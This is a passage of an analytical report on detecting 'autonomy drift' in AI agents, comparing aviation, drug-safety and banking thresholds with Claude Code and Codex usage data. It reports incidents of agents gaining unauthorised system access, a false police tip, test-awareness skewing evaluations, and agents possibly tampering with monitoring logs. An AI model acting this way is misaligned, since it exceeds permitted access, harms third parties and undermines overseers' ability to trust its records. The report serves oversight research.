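Turn length can also mislead by falling even when the user delegates just as much work. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and an agent that divides its work among several helpers can do more in a shorter turn.

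### Approvals and interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show a trend over time. They suggest that individual users loosen their control as they gain experience, but the share for the whole product also depends on how many beginners join.

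Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. The figures fit this interpretation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Either way, an indicator based only on approvals would show control falling and miss the rise in interruptions.

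Claude's own questions are another check. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The study does not establish that it stopped at the right moments.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so the improvement is uncertain. But a rule that treated every fall in interventions as a warning would have flagged this period, even though results seem to have improved.

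The data on other companies' agents cover more kinds of work but show less about supervision. About 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications too, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The true share of supervised actions is therefore probably below 73%, though customers may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see.

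By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had moved away from approving each step. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Neither figure continues the earlier series, because the first covers only how sessions start and the second includes users who did either of these things even once.

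The switch to auto mode as the default in August makes the old series even harder to continue. In auto mode a classifier checks each action, so an analyst can no longer assume that a session without manual approvals went unchecked. If the analyst counts auto-mode sessions as auto-approved, the auto-approved share jumps within days. If not, it may fall just as users stop seeing most prompts. The analyst would need a new definition and baseline.

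### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI publishes more about the size of the tasks people delegate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff used Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. Automated classifiers sorted the requests so that researchers did not have to read them. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026.

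An AI model measures the size of a task by estimating how long an experienced person would need for it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about the study, gives starting values of 35.4% and 2.1%. By these figures, the share with eight-hour requests rose about twelvefold, while Johnston and colleagues describe the increase since the start of the year as nearly tenfold. The estimates come from a random sample of 0.1% of users, and OpenAI treats them as directional rather than exact.

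The size of the tasks a model can complete doesn't show how long it runs unsupervised. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but Anthropic reports that only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasts longer than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need, in a setting without interruptions or real consequences. In practice, the model works at its own speed, asks questions and gets interrupted. OpenAI's figures likewise show what people ask for, but not how closely they supervise the work.

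People can also delegate more by running several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported in June that over 60% of users ran more than one task at once at some point in the day, up from less than half in mid-April. At OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, equivalent to two or three agents running around the clock. A user can reach that total without any single turn being especially long.

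Outsiders can also measure some of this. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code's activity records with productivity data and sorts agents into categories using thresholds for turn length and human involvement. Crossing a threshold does not require anyone to review the agent.

### Reviews that follow from a model's capabilities

The companies' safety frameworks require reviews mainly when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four entries under the heading "Capability or usage threshold": two on chemical and biological weapons, one on AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one on AI that automates research.

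Usage is part of the policy's entry on sabotage, which covers systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. The policy does not define how much reliance or access is enough. The entry applies first to AI used inside AI companies, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or tested.

The entry on research does contain numbers. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to 9 times more computing power, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, equivalent to 81 times more.

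This second test is close to a threshold on a trend. Its baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models, so later AI-assisted progress cannot raise it. But the test measures how fast models improve, and users could give existing models far more autonomy without affecting the result.

Anthropic also reviews its models on a regular schedule, publishing a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. The 30 days don't include the time the company takes to reach that determination.

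One rule in the policy does depend on how Anthropic uses a model. Its risk reports must cover any internal model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This is the policy's closest equivalent to an autonomy trigger, but it applies to a kind of use rather than a rise in use, and it does not define "large-scale".

Capability thresholds are not necessarily easier to apply. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic found it increasingly difficult in February 2026 to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold then in force, and the assessment had become more subjective than the company wanted. Anthropic has also revised the policy often. The July 2026 version is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026, so anyone comparing reviews from different years needs to allow for changes in the rules.

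Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with newer laws, also sets out three tiers for loss of control. In the top tier, a model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. They describe what a model can do, so a moderately capable model would not move up a tier if customers left it unattended all day.

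The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases its alert thresholds on capability tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies typically schedule these tests, for example during training, before deployment and after it. A test after deployment may catch a capability that earlier tests missed, but it does not measure how much independence users give the model.

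### Reviews that follow from an incident

OpenAI set a much shorter deadline after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine agents' actions and available reasoning during training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

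In drug safety, a medicine normally stays on sale while reviewers work out whether a flag reflects a real problem. OpenAI's rule instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. That is practical for a training job, which staff can stop and restart, but less so for a product that customers depend on. The monitoring also needs a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

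OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring that the company was using on its agents' internal traffic by October, starting with probes of the model's internal activity and ending with a response by people. This resembles how drug regulators narrow many flags to a few for expert assessment. But the system looks for unauthorised behaviour in particular runs, whereas autonomy drift can consist entirely of behaviour users have authorised.

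Laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. TensorFeed dates the law to September 2025 and says it took effect in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has similar rules for serious incidents. Both also require companies to publish or maintain a framework for assessing severe risks.

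The table lists the main triggers. "Who acts" includes people who carry out a review and companies that must report an incident.

| Trigger | Type | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular risk report | Calendar | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Capability and internal use | Anthropic publishes an analysis | 30 days |
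| An OpenAI model reaches "High" | Capability | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | Before release |
| An OpenAI model reaches "Critical" | Capability | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | During development |
| Likely breach of a critical security boundary in OpenAI's research | Incident | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes to rule it out or pause |
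| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Incident | Developer reports to California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Serious incident under the EU code | Incident | Company reports to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Is there a threshold for a trend in use?

None of these documents sets a number at which a trend in use must lead to a review. The EU code comes closest in law, because it calls for companies to choose "trigger points" for extra tests during a model's life, with user access as one suggested measure. A material change in how people use a model can also be a reason to update the company's risk report. A company could adopt an autonomy threshold under the code, but the code doesn't require one or suggest a value.

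Claude Code has numerical thresholds for a single session. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These thresholds trigger action without a reviewer. But they would not detect a gradual rise in the length or number of sessions in which the classifier blocks nothing.

Companies may have internal thresholds that they do not publish. In its February study, Anthropic calls for more monitoring after release but considers it too early to require particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action. That objection applies less to a review threshold, which would let users supervise in their own way and require the company only to investigate large changes.

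In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such assessors could examine a usage trend if they had the data, but without a threshold they would have to decide for themselves when a change was worth examining.

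### A fixed limit of 30 minutes

The examples below apply the older fields' rules to an invented series based on the rise in Claude Code's longest turns. The series starts at 25 minutes and rises by 1.4 minutes a week, reaching 44.6 minutes in week 14. Its start and end are close to those of the real rise, but all the weekly values are illustrative.

A fixed limit, like the one on engine shutdowns, would trigger an alarm in week 4 if set at 30 minutes, because the value reaches 30.6 that week, ten weeks before the rise ends. However, 30 minutes is an arbitrary limit for agents. The engine limit reflects the risk that the second engine will also fail before the aircraft can land. A similar limit for agents would need evidence of how the risk changes with each unattended minute, which the published figures on turn length do not provide.

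The alarm also goes off only once. The value stays above 30 minutes for the rest of the rise, so if a review in week 4 found no problem, nothing would trigger a second review at 45 minutes. A company could add limits at 40 and 50 minutes, but it would have to justify those as well.

What counts as a long run also depends on the task. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption, 50 times the limit. A limit that suits ordinary programming sessions would flag every deliberate overnight run, just as a bank-angle limit set for airliners would flag aerobatic aircraft.

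Airlines also apply limits to individual flights, which would be hard to copy for Claude Code. If it had a million turns a day (an invented number), 1,000 of them would exceed the 99.9th percentile, too many for a small team to examine. Recalculating the percentile each week would not reduce the work, because one turn in 1,000 would still exceed it, however long turns became. Keeping the limit at the original 25 minutes would at least show whether the share of longer turns was growing.

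### A gap from the recent trend

A simple version of the credit gap would compare each week's value with the average of the latest eight weeks, including the current one. In the invented series, the average rises as fast as the value.

| Week | Value (minutes) | Eight-week average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8 | 29.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 44.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 |
| 52, if the rise continued | 97.8 | 92.9 | 4.9 |

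A threshold of 5 minutes would never give an alarm, even after the longest turns had almost quadrupled in a year, while a threshold of 4 minutes would give one every week. For a steady rise, this rule measures only the speed of change, not how far the value has moved.

The bank regulators' own filter would do even worse on this series. It penalises bends in the trend line, and a perfectly straight rise has none, so the fitted trend matches the data exactly. The gap between them is then zero every week, whatever smoothing parameter the analyst chooses. A gap would open for a while if the series had been flat for a long time before it began to rise. But bank regulators like to have at least ten years of data, and Anthropic's published series of turn lengths covers less than five months.

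The result also depends on the shape of the rise. Suppose the longest turns grow by about 4.3% a week instead of by 1.4 minutes. They still go from 25 to 45 minutes in 14 weeks, but the gap now widens from about 4.5 minutes in week 7 to 6.0 in week 14, so the same 5-minute threshold gives an alarm in week 10. A company that chose its threshold without knowing how autonomy usually grows could easily end up with a rule that never worked.

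Faster growth is easier to detect. The share of Codex users with eight-hour requests rose from 2.1% in December to 25.6% in May. If it grew at a constant rate, about 65% a month, its gap above a three-month average would widen from about 2 percentage points in February to almost 9 in May. A threshold of 3 points would trigger an alarm in March. The values for January to April are assumed, but any path from the December figure to the May figure would have to rise steeply at some point.

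A gap rule can also signal the end of a problem too early. Suppose the longest turns shorten from 45 minutes to 42 over the five weeks after the peak. The eight-week average is then about 43.4 minutes, so the gap is slightly negative. If the rule cancelled its warning at that point, the longest turns would still be 17 minutes longer than in the first week.

### Alert levels from a frozen baseline

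Aviation's alert levels work better on a steady rise if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose the value averaged 25 minutes over the eight weeks before the rise, with a standard deviation of 1, which puts the three alert lines at 26, 27 and 28 minutes. If the first three weeks of the rise bring values of 26.4, 27.8 and 29.2, the series meets all three of ICAO's former conditions by week 3: one value above the top line, two in a row above the middle line and three in a row above the lowest.

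That is a week earlier than under the 30-minute limit, and the analyst does not have to explain why any particular length is dangerous. An alert shows only that the longest turns have become much longer. A reviewer would then have to find out who is running those turns, what the agents are doing and whether the checks still suit the work.

The early alarm depends on a baseline of stable weeks, but Anthropic's published series begins roughly when the rise does. If an analyst had used the first eight weeks of the rise as the baseline, the average would have been 29.9 minutes and the standard deviation 3.2, because the rise itself would have counted as variation. The lines would have been at 33.1, 36.3 and 39.5 minutes, and the first alarm would have come in week 10 instead of week 3.

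Alert levels are also likely to produce many alarms about harmless changes. Airlines have to allow for chance because they have few incidents. But chance barely affects the median of a very large number of turns, so even a small change in who uses the product could set off an alert. Holidays might set one off every year, if Anthropic is right that people start different projects then. An analyst could compare each December with the previous one, but only for a product that had existed for at least a year.

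Indicators expressed as shares are also limited because they cannot exceed 100%. According to Johnston and colleagues, Codex already accounts for 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's staff generate with Codex and ChatGPT, so an alert line above that level would be useless. The share of Claude Code's command-line users with an allow-rule was 49.5% in June 2026 and growing by about one percentage point a week. At that pace it would reach 100% in about a year, so its growth must slow before then. The slowdown could look like users becoming more cautious again, when few would be left who had not already loosened their settings.

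### Comparing one product with another

Drug regulators compare each medicine with the others. The AI equivalent would be to compare the share of high-autonomy sessions across products. Here is an invented example with 1,000 sessions of each product in each period.

| | First quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| High-autonomy share, product A | 6% | 24% |
| High-autonomy share, product B | 3% | 12% |
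| Ratio of A to B | 2 | 2 |
| Chi-squared | 10 | 49 |

Evans and colleagues' rule for drug reports flags product A in both periods, because its ratio is at least 2 and its chi-squared is well above 4. A reviewer who had examined product A in the first quarter and found no problem would have no new reason to look a year later, because the ratio would be the same. The rule doesn't flag product B in either period, because its ratio stays at 0.5 even though its share has quadrupled.

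The rule misses drift that the products share. Such drift is realistic because companies respond to similar user complaints and copy one another's features. By July 2026, for instance, Codex had an "Auto-review" permission mode, which Anthropic used as a comparison when it tested Claude Code's auto mode. If several companies make such modes the default, autonomy could rise in all their products while the ratios between them hardly change.

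A comparison can also flag a difference that the designers intended. In one week in June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex used an external tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. The ratio is 2.8, but a reviewer would learn only that an agent uses more tools than a chatbot. Drug regulators can reduce a similar problem by comparing a heart drug with other heart drugs. Likewise, Codex is easier to compare with Claude Code than with ChatGPT, if OpenAI and Anthropic define the measure the same way.

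Comparisons can be more useful within one company's data. On Anthropic's interface for other companies, 13% of actions on the simplest tasks appeared to have no human involvement, compared with 33% on the most complex. The ratio of 2.5 would pass the same test, and a reviewer would then look at tasks such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. The difference may arise simply because it is hard to approve every step of a very long task, but the reviewer could still check whether other safeguards had replaced those approvals.

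### When new users hide a change

All of these rules can go wrong if the mix of users changes. Suppose a product has 100 users who each run one session a day. Half are experienced and skip manual approval in 40% of their sessions, and the other half are beginners who skip it in 20%, so the overall share is 30%. Then 100 more beginners join, doubling the user base.

| | Experienced users | Beginners | All users |
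|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% of 50 sessions | 20% of 50 sessions | 30% |
| After 100 beginners join | 40% of 50 sessions | 20% of 150 sessions | 25% |
| If both groups also loosen control | 45% of 50 sessions | 25% of 150 sessions | 30% |

The arrival of the beginners lowers the overall share of sessions without manual approval from 30% to 25%, although nobody has become more careful. The number of such sessions rises from 30 to 50 a day. If the share then rises by five percentage points in both groups, the overall share returns to 30%. A fixed limit, a gap rule and an alert level would all give the same result as at the start, although both groups now exercise less control and the number of unapproved sessions has doubled to 60 a day.

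The EMA handles a similar problem by calculating its ratios separately for different world regions. An AI company could group users by experience and apply its threshold to each group. In this example, both groups would show the five-point rise. Anthropic already has the data to do this for Claude Code, since its study compares approval rates by the number of sessions a user has had.

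## Where do the three precedents fail for AI?

The precedents fail for AI mainly where they depend on independent data and a record of past disasters. AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their agents act, and AI has no equivalent of the 24 banking crises on which the credit-gap thresholds are based. Other differences, such as constant software updates, have workable solutions.

### What earlier comparisons carry over

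*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 ways of governing AI models while people use them, rather than during training. The paper looks for lessons in drug-safety surveillance, aviation safety reporting and banks' monitoring of payments for money laundering.

Payment monitoring shows that banks can check customers' identities on a huge scale, and that regulators can adjust reporting thresholds over time instead of fixing them in law. It also depends on international coordination, because criminals move money to places where nobody checks. Ansari takes from drug safety the principle of watching a product as people use it, through a reporting system that the regulator runs and that has to pick out a few severe cases from many minor ones. The lesson from aviation is to separate reporting from liability, and airlines from the bodies that regulate them and investigate their accidents.

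Ansari concludes that none of the three precedents fits AI exactly. Payment monitoring comes closest because, like AI use, it involves vast numbers of small transactions that pass through a limited number of companies. But it is a different part of finance from the credit gap. It flags individual suspicious payments, much as an airline flags single flights outside a limit, so it is little help in detecting a slow change in a total.

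Ansari also reports Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU's AI Act should adopt two aviation principles for incident reporting. People should be able to report without exposing themselves to liability, and independent authorities should investigate. These principles would help after an incident, but they don't determine when a trend needs a review.

In medicine, the comparison with drug safety is known as *algorithmovigilance*, a term Peter Embi introduced in 2021 for monitoring, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. The idea is that an algorithm, like a drug, may work differently in new hospitals and patients, so tests before release are not enough. But Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.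 They consider drug surveillance the closest model for harms that build up over months, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot companion.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical trials and aviation as fields where compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep measurements trustworthy. These comparisons mostly show how to assign institutional roles, such as who reports and who investigates. They give much less guidance on how to choose a numerical threshold.

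### There is no agreed list of disasters

The European Medicines Agency could test its statistical rule against hundreds of side effects it had added to medicines' labels. To calibrate an autonomy threshold the same way, someone would need a list of harms caused by too much autonomy, along with the indicator's value in the months before each one.

General counts of AI incidents do not fill this gap. The Stanford AI Index, which Williams and Scurrell cite, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The harms they survey range from deepfake fraud to wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, and many have nothing to do with how long an agent works unattended. Counts can also rise because of more users or more press attention, as they can for reports about a drug.

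Near misses and limited incidents could partly take the place of disasters, because AI companies, like airlines, record far more than the cases that go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found no others as severe.

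Four incidents are too few to calibrate a threshold well, however large the search that found them. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error connected Claude to the real internet although its instructions described a simulation. They are closer to one repeated failure than to four independent ones, and they reveal little about the agents that customers use. Anthropic had also missed one of them in an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts, so the accuracy of a near-miss count depends on the search that produced it.

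Someone also has to establish which near misses matter. Airlines know that unstable approaches are dangerous because a disproportionate share of accidents follow them, and without any accidents they could only have guessed at the danger.

AI's lack of past disasters matters least for the aviation precedent, because airlines take most of their limits from how they intend aircraft to fly. An AI company could likewise write down how it intends an agent to work and count how often the agent deviates. Reviewers would still have to judge which deviations were dangerous.

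### The product keeps changing

Semaglutide has the same active ingredient today as when it went on sale, so old and new reports concern the same drug. An AI agent can get a new model, new tools and new default settings within months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or users' behaviour changes. It calls for every finding to state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds, and for reviews after major events, such as a new release, as well as regular reviews.

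A baseline from the old version may be useless for the new one, but a company can run both at once by giving the new version to a random half of its users. Suppose each version handles 10,000 sessions, and users skip manual approval in 30% of them on the old version and 33% on the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 percentage points, so the 3-point rise is almost certainly real.

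Such a test measures only the effect of the release, so it won't detect the change if users of both versions become more trusting at the same rate. Comparing each release only with the one before it also hides a gradual rise, as resetting the baseline every year does for airlines.

A company could separate these causes by keeping a small random group on the original version for longer. Suppose the share starts at 30%, and a year later it is 40% in that group and 55% among everyone else. Changes in users' habits account for about 10 points of the rise and changes in the product for about 15. The split is approximate, because some users will stop using the old version and those who remain may not be typical. A company also can't run old software indefinitely, especially if it has security flaws.

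Finance has the least trouble with changing products. Banks have invented many new kinds of loan since the 1960s, but the credit-to-GDP ratio counts all of them as debt, so economists can still compare decades. Product changes disrupt most autonomy indicators more. For example, the share of sessions without manual approval loses its meaning when a classifier takes over approvals, as happened in Claude Code.

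### People want autonomy

Unlike a drug's side effects, autonomy is something people pay for, because an agent that needs approval for every step saves them little time. A rule that treated every rise in autonomy as a fault would keep flagging products for doing what their buyers want, and companies would soon press for a higher threshold.

Drug regulators avoid this problem by counting side effects rather than prescriptions. An AI company could likewise count the unwanted results of autonomy, such as actions that users have to reverse. Those counts would be easier to interpret than the length of a turn, but they start to rise only once agents are doing damage, so a company that relied on them alone would lose most of its lead time.

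Credit is a better comparison because households and firms need loans. The Basel Committee's buffer prepares banks for the losses after a boom without trying to minimise lending. By the same reasoning, an agent would need stronger safeguards as its autonomy grows, but the autonomy itself would not be treated as a failure.

AI agents have no equivalent of capital, which absorbs a loss whatever its cause and which a regulator can require as a percentage. A backup restores deleted files but cannot recall an email, and a spending limit does nothing about a leaked password. A company that has to strengthen its safeguards must therefore first decide which failure to expect, and it often does not know.

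Experience in finance, such as France's minimal buffer increase in 2018, also suggests that people are slow to restrain something they want. An AI company would be more tempted to delay, because it would be judging its own product while its competitors carried on.

### Companies and models can react to monitoring

Monitoring doesn't change what a drug does in the body, although publicity changes what people report. Lenders, however, can adapt to a narrow measure of credit, and pilots who fear punishment can withhold reports.

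AI companies could adapt to a threshold too. If a review were due whenever the longest turns exceeded 45 minutes, a company could make its agent ask a trivial question after 44 minutes, because a question ends the turn. The indicator would stay below the threshold, but users would be supervising the agent no more than before.

Dave and colleagues warn that measurements become distorted once companies aim at them. They simulated the market for AI models to see whether keeping the details of a test secret helps. Secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. They treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is only weak evidence that secret thresholds would work better than published ones.

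AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains why newer Claude models behaved better in tests than an earlier one. If awareness explains the improvement, good test results reveal less about how the models act in ordinary use.

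AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and any other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, researchers do not understand their limits well, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective.

In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might weaken. AISI then tracked the properties that make monitoring possible while testing new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

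Current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehavior, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning (Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*). Rein nevertheless wants companies to treat such records as untrusted and to protect the tools that collect and display them, because an agent that could tamper with those tools could hide what it had done.

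A model's output can distort some autonomy indicators more easily than others. A server's clock records how long a turn lasted, whatever the model writes. The share of actions with human involvement is easier to distort, because Anthropic relies on Claude to classify the actions.

Aviation best handles the problem of subjects who can react to being monitored. Flight recorders collect data without the crew's help, and protection from punishment gives pilots a reason to explain it. It is unclear what would give an AI model a similar reason.

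### The company holds the data and defines the measure

The EMA runs the EU's database of side-effect reports, and bank regulators can use official statistics for credit and GDP. By contrast, the records of an AI agent's work mostly stay with the company that sells the agent. That company also decides what counts as a turn, a session or an autonomous action.

Sometimes a company other than the developer keeps a copy of a model's prompts and responses. Ansari notes that Google's cloud service does this for 60 days for certain models, including several of Anthropic's, whatever the developer's own policy. But when people download a model and run it on their own computers, there may be no central record. A threshold that depends on company data cannot cover that use.

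METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Anthropic had judged that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would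 detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers doubt that the indicators would catch every problem. An indicator that stays below its threshold is reassuring only if it would have crossed the threshold had something been wrong. The review was fairly lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

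METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which the company had revised since its previous risk report.

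Readers cannot easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Access to the data does not settle a disagreement if the threshold is open to interpretation.

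Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) quotes and rejects this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and holds only the authority that Anthropic gives it. METR's later reviews show that it will publish unwelcome conclusions, which partly answers the doubt about its independence. But METR can only publish, so it still lacks the authority of a bank regulator, which can raise a bank's capital requirement.

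More independent access could still help. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking only the ones a company has chosen. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test six claims about a developer's monitors, including that they cover every internal use of its agents. Even preparing data for outsiders can expose a problem. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the incident that its first scan had missed, seven months after it happened.

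Aviation is again the closest match, because airlines hold their own flight data and set many of their own limits. But an airline cannot hide a crash, and an independent agency investigates it.

### Reviews may take longer than releases

A validated drug signal takes about five months to assess. In that time, an AI product updated every two weeks would go through about ten more releases. The share of Claude Code users with rules that skip approval would rise by about 20 percentage points during such a review if it kept its June 2026 pace. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing its risks.

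Even a single obvious error can go unnoticed for a long time. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, but that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and similar cases in October. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

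A threshold on a trend would not have caught the false tip, because one action in one session barely changes an average. The tip is more like an exceedance on a single flight, which an airline usually learns about within three weeks.

Monitoring can be much faster if a company prepares for it. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that, so most of the delay came after human review had begun.

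Slow reviews are less of a problem for autonomy drift than for a single run. Drift builds up over months and persists across releases, so the findings of a review that takes several weeks can still apply to the current version.

Drug regulators are also used to reviewing a product while people are using it, and they can take temporary measures before the review ends, as the EMA's safety committee did with the chikungunya vaccine. Such measures are even easier with software, because a company can restore an earlier default for many users at once, whereas a drug regulator has to reach thousands of doctors. But the company must be willing to annoy its customers, some of whom will have come to depend on the newer setting.

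### Some failures may be too costly to learn from

Drug safety, finance and aviation improved their thresholds after things went wrong. The Basel Committee based its rule on past banking crises, and the FAA restricted helicopters near Reagan National Airport only after 67 people had died. If a highly autonomous AI system could cause a catastrophe, waiting for two dozen examples before choosing a threshold would be too dangerous.

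A long record without disasters also doesn't rule out a serious risk. Under the *rule of three*, a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A thousand product-quarters without a catastrophe would therefore be compatible with a risk of 1 in 333 per product-quarter. At that rate, a company with 20 products could expect a catastrophe about once every four years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is doubtful when the models keep improving.

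Most AI failures so far have been limited, and organisations have learned from some of them. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations.

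However, small failures may not resemble large ones. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, and that reason weakens as models improve. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility of abilities and tendencies changing suddenly as models grow. A threshold set using the mistakes of weaker models might then fail for stronger ones.

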